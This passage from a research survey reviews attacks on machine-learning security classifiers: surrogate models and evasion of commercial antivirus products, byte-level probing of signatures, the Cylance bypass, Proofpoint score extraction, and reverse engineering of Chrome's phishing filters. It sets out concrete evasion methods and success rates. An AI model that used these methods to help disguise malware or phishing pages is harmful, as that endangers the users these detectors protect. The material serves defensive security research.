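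| Target | Plain network | Decision trees | Network given true labels | Network with public data | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 90.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| Sorel, trees | 97.7 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 98.9 |
| Sorel, network | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| AV1 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| AV2 | 82.4 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| AV3 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
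| AV4 | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |

The plain network did much worse on the products than on the research models. Unknown features were probably part of the reason, though the network was also trained with fewer queries and a smaller, less balanced set of programs. Adding public data removed most of the difference. Secret features therefore did not stop an outsider from building a model that usually matched the product's verdicts.

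It is less clear that these surrogates copied their targets. For all four products, the network with public data matched the true labels more often than it matched the product's verdicts. For AV1, it matched 99.1 per cent of the true labels and 97.4 per cent of the verdicts. It had become a good malware detector, but there is little sign that it had learned the product's particular mistakes. Similar caution applies to the network given true labels, which agreed with the two Sorel models only about a quarter of a percentage point more often than the true labels did.

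The best evidence of real copying comes from a test with lower agreement. Rigaki and Garcia attacked the Sorel models again, this time using EMBER's data, on which the Sorel models were right only 91.2 and 90.5 per cent of the time. The tree surrogates agreed with them on up to 96.3 and 96.5 per cent of the programs, but were right on only 89.0 and 90.7 per cent. The surrogates must therefore have learned many of the targets' mistakes. In this test, however, the attacker knew the features.

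### From copies to evasion

The researchers then disguised malware with two existing attack programs, MAB and GAMMA, which altered each file according to the surrogate's output. MAB tries various changes and then undoes the unnecessary ones, while GAMMA searches for harmless content to add. The table gives the percentage of malware that each product detected when the attacker used the network with public data. The researchers first kept the products offline so that updates would not disturb the experiment, and later connected them to the internet.

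| Product | Offline: unaltered | Offline: MAB | Offline: GAMMA | Online: unaltered | Online: MAB | Online: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 89.0 | 79.5 | 56.2 | 88.9 | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| AV2 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AV3 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 47.7 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 82.1 |
| AV4 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 99.9 | 94.2 | 99.9 |

Offline, 44 per cent of the malware disguised with GAMMA got past AV1 and 52 per cent got past AV3. But AV1 had missed 11 per cent of the unaltered malware and AV3 had missed 23 per cent, so the disguise raised their miss rates by only about 33 and 29 percentage points.

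Closer agreement between the surrogate and the product did little to help malware evade detection. AV1 detected 57.5 per cent of the malware disguised with the plain network, which had agreed with it at most 78.6 per cent of the time. It detected 56.2 per cent of the malware disguised with the network that used public data, which had agreed with it 97.4 per cent of the time. The surrogates imitated AV2 best, but it was also the hardest product to evade.

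The researchers also used the three research models as surrogates, which required no queries to the products for training. The results were similar, so the 4,000 queries gained the attacker very little in this experiment. Rigaki and Garcia argue that a published model will go out of date, while an attacker can keep retraining a surrogate. That may be true over several years.

Connecting the products to the internet helped most of them much more than keeping their features secret had. Once online, AV3 and AV4 detected over 99 per cent of the unaltered malware, and GAMMA no longer had any effect on AV4. The attacker had imitated the offline product, but the online one also had updates and help from the vendor's servers. AV1 gained almost nothing from being online.

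The age of the malware makes these rates hard to apply to new attacks. Most of it first appeared between 2018 and 2020, and the researchers tested the products in August 2022. Vendors had years to study it, but Rigaki and Garcia suggest that some may pay less attention to old malware. New samples could therefore be easier or harder to disguise.

The products also only scanned the files, and some might have caught the malware once it ran. Both attack programs are supposed to preserve the malware's behaviour, but a scan can't confirm that, so some of the files that passed may have been broken and harmless.

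### Learning tactics on a surrogate

An attacker can also use a surrogate to train an evasion program. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results) to train a program to disguise Android malware from a surrogate. The program learned which change to make next and when to submit the result. It then applied these tactics to the real detector, which returned only a hard label. If the detector flagged the app, the program could change it further and try again.

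The program could add pieces of code from harmless apps but could not remove anything. The researchers let earlier attacks choose from the same changes, so that differences in success would reflect the attacks' strategies. They used seven detectors and three sets of features. The surrogate was trained on different data from the target, and could also use different features or be a different kind of model.

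On average, 78.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 20.9 to 39.2 per cent over earlier attacks, which implies that those succeeded roughly 57 to 65 per cent of the time. Earlier attacks often relied on confidence scores, which in this comparison had to come from the surrogate. Their lower success suggests that a surrogate's scores are a poor guide to the real detector, but the evidence is weak because the attacks also differed in other ways.

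The researchers also compared two uses of a surrogate across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. The attacker either disguised an app on the surrogate and sent the finished version to the target, or transferred the disguising tactics instead. Transferring the tactics succeeded 82 per cent more often. If 40 per cent of the finished apps had passed, for example, the tactics would have succeeded about 73 per cent of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the target's answers, which an attacker can use when transferring tactics but not when sending a finished app. A surrogate can thus be useful even if malware disguised on it often fails against the target.

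The three feature sets in this study overlapped a great deal. One set was a subset of another, and the third extended that same set by grouping similar functions. All three came from the app's files rather than from running the app, so the attacker had guessed the right kind of feature even when the exact set was wrong. Secrecy might protect a detector better if the detector analyzed apps as they ran while the attacker's surrogate examined only their files.

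### Whether complex detectors held out longer

The seven Android detectors ranged from a linear SVM to deep neural networks, and the average attack success rate against them was 78.8 per cent. If each detector counted equally towards that average, at most one could have stopped every attack, because two would have kept the average to about 71 per cent or less. The more complex detectors were not immune as a group, although success rates could still have varied widely between detectors.

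The two Sorel models allow a closer comparison because they shared the same features and dataset. The neural network was as easy to imitate as the tree model, but MAB got less malware past it. Rigaki and Garcia suggest that the network's decision boundary may be more complex and so harder for a surrogate to learn.

A later paper by the same researchers, which memeology reposted in *MEME vs PPO*, suggests a possible reason. It compared the features that contributed most to the verdicts of each target and its surrogate. The two shared nine of their top ten features for the EMBER detector and about seven for the Sorel tree model. The overlap was much lower for the Sorel network, even though the surrogate agreed with more than 98 per cent of its verdicts. An attacker who changes the features that matter to such a surrogate may barely change those that matter to the network.

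These surrogates were tree models, so the poor overlap could be due to the difference in model type and not to complexity. But model type can't fully explain it, because in the 2022 tests a neural surrogate with 98.9 per cent agreement also had little success against the Sorel network. This is the best evidence in these experiments that complexity offers some protection, although it made imitation less useful rather than preventing it. The results don't show that neural networks are safer than trees in general, since the random forests in the DREBIN experiments were much harder to evade than the neural networks.

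The antivirus products were more elaborate than any of the research models, but GAMMA reduced AV1's detection rate by more than a third while barely affecting AV2. A vendor could not have predicted this difference just from knowing that both products combined several methods.

Adversarial training gave clearer protection on Android. When McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors on malware disguised by their own attack, fewer than 17 per cent of attacks succeeded, even though the attacker now had white-box access. A hardened detector with nothing hidden was thus much safer than the average ordinary detector that revealed only its verdicts. The protection weakened when attackers could alter malware in ways the defender had not trained on. It also weakened when detectors were regularly retrained to keep up with new malware, unless the researchers adapted the retraining to preserve the protection.

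### Attackers who need no copy

Both the argument for complexity and the reply to it are weaker if an attacker doesn't need a copy. Rigaki and Garcia also ran their attack programs directly against the antivirus products, which got more malware through than using any of the copies did. Complexity could therefore make every copy useless without making this direct probing any harder. However, the AV2 results show that even a copy with 99 per cent agreement can be almost useless for evasion.

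The number of programs the attacker wants to disguise affects which method needs fewer queries. GAMMA makes 210 queries per program, so 4,000 queries, enough to train a surrogate, would disguise 19 programs directly. An attacker with fewer than 19 programs would save queries by skipping the surrogate. Disguising a thousand programs directly would take 210,000 queries, while training a surrogate and checking each finished program once would take about 5,000, though fewer of those programs would pass.

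Direct attacks on the products were also slow, and the vendor of an online product might notice them. The researchers stopped MAB's unfinished attack on AV4 after 24 hours. In her doctoral thesis, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring such constraints. She lists eleven black-box attacks on Windows malware detectors. Eight of them needed a score from the detector, and none limited the number of queries.

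Training a surrogate is less conspicuous, because the attacker can query the product with ordinary, unaltered programs. Avoiding notice matters less to an attacker with an offline copy of the product. Rigaki and Garcia suggest that vendors could slow attackers by delaying the product's answers. Delays would make surrogates more attractive, but attackers who switched to them would probably get less malware through.

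## Commercial antivirus and email filters under test

Rigaki and Garcia's surrogates usually matched the antivirus products' verdicts but did little to help malware get past them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Breaking the Black Box* that this is because such surrogates never learn which parts of a file the verdict depends on. Their system, AVHunter, tries to find those parts from hard labels alone.

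The researchers tested eleven products that scan Windows programs: the open-source scanner ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. The simulated attacker ran each product on their own computer and could scan as many files as they liked, but saw only whether the product flagged each one. The researchers collected 241,070 programs, half of them malware, and kept a sixth for testing.

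### How probing finds the decisive bytes

One of the oldest methods in antivirus products is the signature, a rule that flags files that contain particular bytes. If a rule flags any program with a certain sequence of 12 bytes, changing one of those bytes breaks the match, no matter how large the rest of the program is. The product then passes the file unless another rule flags it.

AVHunter finds such bytes by elimination. It blanks out part of a flagged program and has the product scan what is left. If the product now passes the file, the blanked part contained something needed for detection. If the product still flags it, the remaining part is enough to trigger detection. Repeating this on smaller and smaller parts narrows the search to a single byte. It takes 20 halvings to get from the roughly one million bytes of a 1 MB program to one byte, which fits the study's average of 19.2 queries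 per byte.

Another rule may still match, so AVHunter neutralises the byte it has found and searches again until the antivirus product no longer flags the file. This took an average of 66.5 queries per malware sample, which implies that detection of a typical sample depends on three or four bytes.

The number of decisive bytes matters because the search would end at some byte even if the detector added up weak evidence from the whole file. That byte would only have tipped the total, so neutralising it would change almost nothing and the search would keep finding more. Yang and colleagues therefore stopped at 20. On average across the eleven products, 93.26 per cent of the samples had fewer than 20 decisive bytes, so most verdicts did depend on a small number of bytes.

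ClamAV publishes its signatures, so the researchers could use it to check the method. They located the matching signature in 96.64 per cent of the samples, and in 97.39 per cent of those it overlapped with the bytes that probing had found. The commercial vendors keep their signatures secret, so outsiders can't run the same check on their products.

These results count against the argument that complexity protects a classifier. A product may contain a huge number of rules, along with learned models, but only the few that match a particular file affect its verdict, and the rest catch other malware. If three rules match, an attacker has to defeat only those three to disguise the file, whether the product contains a thousand rules or ten million.

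Complexity may have protected the products better on the remaining 6.74 per cent of samples, which are the most likely to have triggered a learned model or a rule that weighs many properties together. Yang and colleagues left these samples out of the main analysis, so the study does not show how hard they would be to get past the products.

### Surrogates that copy the products' mistakes

An attacker who probes a product learns about one file at a time. To generalise to other files, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network for each product on the files they had probed. Each network takes a program's raw bytes and predicts both the product's verdict and which regions, each a few dozen bytes long, the verdict depends on.

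On new malware, the marked regions contained 85.07 per cent of the decisive bytes that probing had found, although they made up only 0.05 per cent of the files (about 500 bytes in a 1 MB program). More than a third of the regions, and nearly two thirds for Windows Defender, contained none of the bytes that probing had found. These marks may be wrong, though the researchers suggest that some of the regions are decisive and that probing missed them.

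The networks agreed with their targets on 97.43 per cent of the test files. For comparison, the researchers trained the two best surrogate designs from Rigaki and Garcia's work, which learn from verdicts without information about decisive bytes. These reached 94.67 and 94.50 per cent.

This is better evidence of copying than Rigaki and Garcia's tests gave, because the products were right about only 91.46 per cent of the files on average, and a perfect malware detector would have agreed with them no more often than that. All three kinds of surrogate agreed with the products more often, so they must have learned some of the products' mistakes. The clearest case is F-Prot, an older product. It was right about only 66 per cent of the files, but the two ordinary surrogates agreed with it on more than 94 per cent.

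### Why a close copy can be useless

A surrogate can agree with a product on nearly all ordinary files and still predict poorly how the product will classify altered ones.

A surrogate trained on verdicts from the rule that looks for 12 particular bytes may have learned that programs in this malware family are small, call certain system functions and contain random-looking data. It flags the same programs as the product, but for different reasons. If the attacker adds a lot of harmless content, those measurements change and the surrogate may pass the program, but the product still flags it because the 12 bytes remain. If the attacker instead changes one of the 12 bytes, the product passes the program, but the surrogate still flags it because its measurements hardly change. In both cases the surrogate wrongly predicts the product's verdict, even if the two agree on every unaltered program.

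Yang and colleagues tested this by disguising malware in three ways. Two were the existing general-purpose methods GAMMA, which Rigaki and Garcia had also used, and MalGuise. Both used only the verdicts of AVHunter's surrogate. The third changed the regions that the surrogate had marked as decisive. The table shows the percentage of disguised malware that got past each product, next to the surrogate's agreement with that product.

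| Product | Surrogate's agreement | GAMMA | MalGuise | Marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 96.8 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 75.0 |
| Windows Defender | 97.3 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 82.2 |
| Kaspersky | 98.3 | 8.9 | 26.3 | 86.1 |
| ESET | 98.2 | 35.6 | 12.5 | 85.1 |
| Avast | 97.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 79.9 |
| AVG | 97.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 80.1 |
| Dr.Web | 97.8 | 3.0 | 40.1 | 92.5 |
| Vba32 | 95.8 | 9.4 | 55.2 | 90.8 |
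| Ikarus | 98.4 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 75.0 |
| F-Prot | 97.9 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 85.8 |
| McAfee | 96.9 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 89.1 |
| Average | 97.43 | 9.43 | 20.87 | 83.78 |

All three methods used the same surrogate for each product, so differences in agreement between surrogate and product cannot explain why the third method did so much better. Higher agreement did not help the general-purpose methods either. MalGuise got only 7 per cent of its malware past Ikarus, whose surrogate had the highest agreement, but 55 per cent past Vba32, whose surrogate had the lowest.

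The evasion rates appear to count only malware that the product flagged in its unaltered form. F-Prot misclassified a third of all the test files, so it must have missed most of the unaltered malware unless it flagged a great many harmless programs. If those misses had counted as evasions, GAMMA's rate could not have been as low as 6 per cent.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of knowing the decisive regions. Yang and colleagues had trained AVHunter's surrogate on altered files to make it hard to fool. GAMMA and MalGuise may have failed partly because they rarely found a version that passed the surrogate and was worth trying on the product. They might have done better with an ordinary surrogate or direct access to the product. The researchers also did not apply the third method to randomly chosen regions of the same size, which would have shown how much of its success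 came from choosing the right ones.

Some of the disguised programs may also have stopped working. Of the 48 samples the researchers checked, 44 still worked after changes to the marked regions, 44 after GAMMA's changes and 39 after MalGuise's. If the successful evasions were broken at the same rate, the third method's evasion rate would fall from about 84 to 77 per cent.

In a separate test, the researchers took malware samples that each surrogate had correctly flagged and altered them with common techniques. AVHunter's surrogates still flagged 89.86 per cent on average, while the two ordinary designs flagged 62.51 and 59.46 per cent. The study does not report how many of these files the products themselves flagged. But if the products caught them at the same rate as malware altered by GAMMA and MalGuise, they would have caught roughly 80 to 90 per cent. In that case, an attacker relying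 on the ordinary surrogates would have wrongly expected many files to get past the product.

Yang and colleagues also removed the marked regions from their trained networks' input without retraining the networks. Agreement fell from 97.43 to 89.79 per cent, and detection of altered malware fell from 89.86 to 55.95 per cent. The first drop overstates how much the regions contribute to agreement, because these networks had learned to rely on them. The ordinary surrogates, which never had that information, still reached about 94.5 per cent. A fairer estimate is that knowing the regions adds about three percentage points of agreement on ordinary files and much more on altered ones.

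When the researchers placed a decisive region in harmless programs, nine of the eleven products raised false alarms, on average for 81.33 per cent of the programs. The other two, ESET and F-Prot, raised none, probably because their rules require further conditions. The false alarms support the claim that the regions reflect the products' actual rules. They also suggest that someone who knew the regions could make a product block legitimate software.

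### What the knowledge cost

Hiding the rules of antivirus products hindered attackers who relied on a surrogate's verdicts, as the poor results of GAMMA and MalGuise show. But AVHunter, which also received only hard labels, could use different queries to learn from the products' answers which bytes were decisive.

The training set contained about 100,000 malware samples. At 66.5 queries each, probing them all would take about 6.7 million queries per product. Rigaki and Garcia had allowed their attacker 4,000 queries, enough to probe about 60 samples at that rate. Probing took little time because the products ran locally and put no limit on scans. At the reported average of 1.91 seconds per sample, the whole training set would take a little over two days.

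An attacker with only a few programs to disguise would again need fewer queries without a surrogate. Training a surrogate makes more sense for an attacker who expects to lose access to the product or wants to study the vendor's rules in general. Yang and colleagues mention that a competitor could use a surrogate to offer an unauthorised copy of the product.

The study's results apply most directly to a scanner that anyone can install and run offline, because the vendor cannot see or limit the queries.

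### Seven months of updates

An attacker's knowledge of the products went out of date slowly, even though vendors update them constantly. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after three and seven months. The other four were discontinued or available only as offline tools. Average agreement fell from 97.53 to 96.39 and then to 95.94 per cent, a total loss of 1.59 percentage points. Windows Defender changed most, by 2.29 points, and ESET least, by 0.21.

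The researchers also rescanned the malware they had disguised by changing the marked regions. Its average evasion rate fell by 7.26 points over the seven months, with the largest drops against Windows Defender (16.08 points) and ClamAV (14.20).

Real attackers could not count on their knowledge lasting this long. The researchers kept their disguised malware in isolated test environments, but malware in circulation reaches vendors, who can write new rules for it. In addition, three quarters of the samples came from two public collections released in 2020 and 2021. Vendors have little reason to revise rules that already catch old malware, so rules for recent malware may change faster.

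The test covered only static scanning, in which the product examines a file without running it. A product that misses malware in a static scan may still catch it when it runs, or with help from the vendor's servers, as most of the online products did in Rigaki and Garcia's tests. AVHunter shows that the static part of these products often depends on a few bytes, but gives little evidence of how well all the layers work together. The researchers also excluded files larger than 1 MB. Two of the eleven products, Avast and AVG, belong to the same company and gave almost identical results, so the results are not all independent.

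Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors could update signatures more often, choose at random among several independent sets of patterns, or give misleading answers to anyone who seems to be probing. They tested none of these. Random choice would make probing take more work, but repeated queries could weaken that defence, as they weakened randomised votes. Misleading answers would be risky in a product that people use to check whether their own computers are infected.

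### Cylance: a hidden model on the customer's computer

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security firm reverse engineered an antivirus product from Cylance. The company, which BlackBerry had recently acquired, relied unusually heavily on machine learning. Its product ran on customers' computers, so every customer received a copy of the model.

Cylance had obfuscated the code to make it hard to read and had encrypted the model. But the program had to decrypt the model to use it, so it also contained the key. The researchers found that they could score any file with the product's own code, and that its log already recorded scores between −1,000 and 1,000. They learned more about the design from patents and public talks. They described themselves as "not AI experts", and Adi Ashkenazy, their firm's chief executive, says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance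 AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week.

The model was fairly complex. It computed 7,000 features for each file, which a neural network converted into 256 values, then another 256, and finally a single score. A network of that size has about 1.9 million weights. A separate mechanism could override the score if a file closely resembled one on a list of exceptions.

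This complexity did rule out the researchers' first idea, which was to make malware resemble a program on the list of exceptions. They gave up on it because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They then noticed that many of the model's features depended only on which pieces of text a file contained, and text is easy to add. The list of exceptions also suggested which harmless programs the model might favour. One entry was a popular online game, and adding text from that game made almost any malware look harmless to the model.

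The bias in Cylance's model was general, so the same added text worked on many files. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that about 84 per cent of 384 malicious files passed in the first test. A later version of the attack got 340 of the 384 past the model, or 88.54 per cent. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50 per cent, and describes the effort required as low on either figure.

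Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, conceded to Vice that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of attributes found in harmless files. Ashkenazy thought the bias existed because the model had been wrongly flagging games. If so, an effort to make the product more accurate on legitimate software also made it easier to evade. The model's 7,000 features did not prevent evasion, because a small group of them could outweigh the rest.

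BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. On 21 July, three days after the researchers published, the company announced three changes. It added checks to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, changed the model to detect when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. These changes altered what the model relied on without making it more secret. Ashkenazy had similarly recommended making the model less dependent on text, but he also thought Cylance would want to make the product harder to reverse engineer.

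It is unclear how well the repair worked. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing company, altered common malware with the original technique and some others, and that the updated business product detected every variation. BlackBerry Cylance requested the test, and the summary it published does not give the number of samples. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to find others. It based this view on attacks against image classifiers, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes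 such attacks harder.

The incident also offers some support for restricting access. Ashkenazy said that his firm had tried to obtain a product from a competitor, CrowdStrike, but that it was "technically harder to get". The researchers chose Cylance's product because it was easy to download, though a determined attacker might have kept trying to get CrowdStrike's.

Reading obfuscated code may since have become easier. Elze (2026) argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models are already useful for systematically reverse engineering defensive products.

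### Proofpoint: scores in message headers

Proofpoint, which sells email filtering to organisations, kept its model private, but its filter wrote the model's scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide from readers. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had rated a message. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that used collected scores to build what they called a "copy-cat" model.

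PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the method, following a case record from ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The researchers compared the scores in the headers and picked one that seemed to reflect the filter's overall rating of a message. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, then examined the network to see which words raised the score and which, such as "unsub" and "software", lowered it. According to the record, they used what they learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter and bypassed it.

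A whole-number score between 1 and 999 can give an attacker almost ten bits of information, compared with at most one for a hard label. Because the scores were attached to ordinary mail, the researchers could train their copy on messages with no suspicious pattern of queries.

The public accounts omit how often the copy agreed with the real filter and what share of the researchers' emails got through. They show that the copy revealed something useful about the filter, but do not include enough information to compare its usefulness with that of the antivirus surrogates.

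The issue received a vulnerability number in March 2020, which is unusual for a weakness of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine.

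Proofpoint's advisory recommends changes to customers' settings but does not announce any change to the copied model. Outsiders could obtain scores when a customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages with the headers still attached. Proofpoint told customers to prevent these replies by having the filter reject mail to non-existent recipients. Customers could also stop adding the score header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective.

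In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS still recommended withholding information to hinder surrogate models. Its suggestions included publishing fewer technical details, making outputs less precise and limiting queries. Removing the email header that shows the filter's scores would take away the data that made Pearce and Landers's copy possible, with little loss to the customer. Senders who can see where their messages land would still have hard labels, which give the filter's decision without a score.

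Proofpoint's newer engine may be a stronger defence. The company says the engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so that scores collected in bulk cannot be used to reverse engineer it. The benefit depends on how much the recipients' filters differ, as it does when each organisation has its own key. The advisory gives no test results for the newer engine.

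## Reverse engineering of Chrome's phishing filter

Cylance's customers received a copy of its model because the product ran on their own computers. Google Chrome's phishing filter also runs on the user's computer. Researchers reverse engineered it in 2016 and again in 2023, by which time Google had added a second, much more complex model. Chrome had over a billion users at the time of the first study and about three billion by 2024.

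Chrome first compares a page's address with lists of known phishing and malware pages. New phishing pages are not on any list yet, so Chrome also downloads a model from Google and scores the pages that the user visits. If a page's score reaches a threshold, Chrome sends the address to Google's Safe Browsing servers for further checks. Outsiders can reverse engineer the model in the browser, but the further checks run on Google's own machines.

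### Rules stored as hashes

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues studied the filter through Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. The filter was a logistic regression, a kind of linear classifier, with 2,130 scoring rules that used 1,009 features of a page's address, structure and text. The text features were words or phrases of up to five words. Rules with positive weights raised a page's phishing score, and rules with negative weights lowered it.

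The browser needs the weights to score a page, so the researchers could read them from the computer's memory. Google had disguised the features by storing only a hash of each. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length, random-looking string. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash. Chrome hashes what it finds on a page and looks for matches in its list, so it never needs the features in readable form.

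Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features. This revealed 1,807 rules (84.8 per cent) completely and 196 in part, and left 127 hidden. They say the work took about a dozen hours, although the individual search times they list add up to nearly 26. The most heavily weighted rules were slightly better hidden than the rest. The researchers completely recovered the rules for 66 of the 100 largest positive weights and 77 of the 100 largest negative weights.

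### Why hashing guessable words hides little

An attacker who can't reverse a hash can still guess a word, hash it and see whether the result is on the list. The hash function Google used has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, but this offers no protection if there are only a few thousand plausible inputs. Some of the filter's features recorded the last part of a web address, such as ".com". The researchers tried about 8,000 such endings and found 69 of the features in five minutes.

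There are more possible words than address endings, but still few enough for a computer to search. A 26-letter alphabet gives about 217 billion strings of up to eight letters. Liang and colleagues could rule out most of these in advance, and their search for single words of up to eight letters took one minute and revealed 186 features.

Every feature went through the same hash function, so an attacker could hash a guess once and compare it with the whole list. Websites prevent this by adding a different random string to each password before hashing it. If Google had done this for each feature, an attacker would have had to hash every guess once per feature, but Chrome would have had to do the same for every word on every page. A single secret key for all the features would not have helped, because Chrome would have needed a copy to hash the page, and an attacker could have extracted it.

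Liang and colleagues also considered whether Google could use longer phrases. There are too many five-word combinations to try them all, but an attacker can take phrases from real text. The researchers recovered 292 of the 432 text features in 8.8 hours by searching collections of text in seven languages. A phrase helps a filter only if it appears on pages the filter checks, and an attacker can usually collect similar pages.

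### Working out a page's score

The filter multiplies each rule's weight by the values of the rule's features, then adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁ + Σ (weight × product of the rule's feature values)

The first weight, *w*₁, applies to every page. The other rules have between one and four features each. Most features have a value of 1 if the page has the property and 0 if it does not, while some take values in between. The filter converts the total into a score:

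score = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*)

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, which was also the threshold for a suspicious page.

The researchers published two of the weights as examples. One rule has a single feature and a weight of 2.524. A page that matches only this rule scores 0.93 if *w*₁ is zero. The other rule has two features and a weight of −1.269. If the page also matches this rule, the total falls to 1.255 and the score to 0.78, which is still suspicious. Matching another rule with the same weight would bring the total to −0.014 and the score to 0.496, just under the threshold.

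Scores close to 1 are easier to lower than they look. One of the test pages, an imitation of Chase Bank's login page, scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a total of about 6.6. Adding six text features reduced the score to 0.2784, a total of about −1.0. The features lowered the total by about 1.3 each on average, close to the size of the negative weight in the example.

The multiplication also explains why partly recovered rules were useful. If a rule with three features counts towards phishing, removing any one of them makes the product zero, so the attacker only needs to know one. A rule that counts against phishing takes effect only if the page has all of its features, so Liang and colleagues chose rules with a single feature for additions.

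They tested the attack by altering 100 recent phishing pages, all of which then passed the filter. When they added features of the page's structure, a page needed 2.2 additions on average and never more than six. When they added text features, the average was 3.7, though one page needed 17. Removing suspicious features also worked on every page and never took more than five changes. The filter had 2,130 rules, but a phisher only had to outweigh the few that a particular page matched.

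### An attack that used only the score

Attackers did not need to recover the rules to evade the filter. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared three attackers against Chrome's filter. The first knew the rules and their weights, the second knew only the rules, and the third knew neither but could see the score of any page. All three got every test page past the filter, in less than a second per page on average, without changing how the pages looked or worked.

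The third attacker made changes and kept those that lowered the score. This would have been harder if the filter had returned only a label without a score. But the filter ran on the attacker's own computer, where Google could neither withhold the score nor limit attempts. Hashing the features did not affect this attack.

Lei and colleagues could not use the attack directly on Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a commercial phishing detector with a secret design, because TrafficLight did not reveal a score. They instead tried pages they had altered to get past Chrome's filter. In the most successful test, 81.25 per cent of these pages also got past TrafficLight. Withholding the score therefore prevented the direct attack but gave limited protection against pages altered to get past another filter.

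Some of the filter's complexity may have helped attackers. Lei and colleagues identified rules whose features appeared in no other rule, so an attacker could add or remove those features without affecting other rules. They also found rules that an attacker could trigger together, because one rule's features were a subset of another's. Disabling either group did not make the filter less accurate on unaltered pages. A smaller set of rules might therefore have been just as accurate and harder to exploit.

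The researchers also proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares each new page with phishing pages that the filter recently detected. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test. However, Pelican needs an earlier version of the page that the filter detected, and a phisher who tests drafts privately and publishes only the finished page may leave none.

### A deep network with hidden labels

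Google later added an image classifier to Chrome, which Miao, Feng and colleagues examined in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). The classifier judges a page by what it displays, so invisible changes to the page's code are no longer enough to evade detection. Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to a neural network with 55 hidden layers. The network outputs 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for different types of phishing. If any of the 18 phishing scores exceeds its threshold, Chrome treats the page as potential phishing.

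Google had hashed the names of the 18 types. The researchers inferred from the results on real phishing pages that the types probably stood for commonly imitated companies, such as Microsoft and Netflix. An attacker can lower the highest phishing score without knowing what its label means.

The researchers copied the network from the browser's memory. It was only 3 megabytes and in a simplified format designed for small devices, which did not support calculating gradients. The attack needed the gradient to work out which pixels to change, so they rebuilt the network in a standard format. On a test of 20 pages, the original and rebuilt networks both classified every page correctly.

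They then altered 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had flagged, and all 135 passed. Each altered image took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare on an ordinary processor. Because the attacker had white-box access, the network's depth was far less of an obstacle than it is to someone trying to recover weights from hard labels.

The changes were visible, but people found them hard to spot. Miao and colleagues showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located changes in 34 per cent of the altered pages and reported changes in 33 per cent of the originals. Ordinary users would not be looking for changes, so they would probably notice even fewer.

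Chrome still used the older classifier alongside the new image classifier, and the 2016 method still worked on the older one. Of the 135 pages, 115 already passed the older classifier and only 20 needed changes to get past it, so the image classifier added a lot of detection even though attackers could evade it.

### Hardening the image classifier

Miao and colleagues also retrained the network on 50 of their altered pages, after which it detected all of the remaining 85. In a separate test without retraining, they smoothed each screenshot before classifying it, which restored detection of 92 of the 135 altered pages (68 per cent). Both measures change how the network responds to altered images, and would still do so if Google published the network.

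However, the researchers tested both defences only with pages they had altered to fool the original network, and did not design new pages to fool the hardened versions. If Google shipped a hardened network, an attacker could copy it and prepare new pages against it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may find ways around both defences. They did not report how many legitimate pages the hardened versions would flag, which matters because the filter checks so many harmless pages.

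### How the filter performed on ordinary phishing

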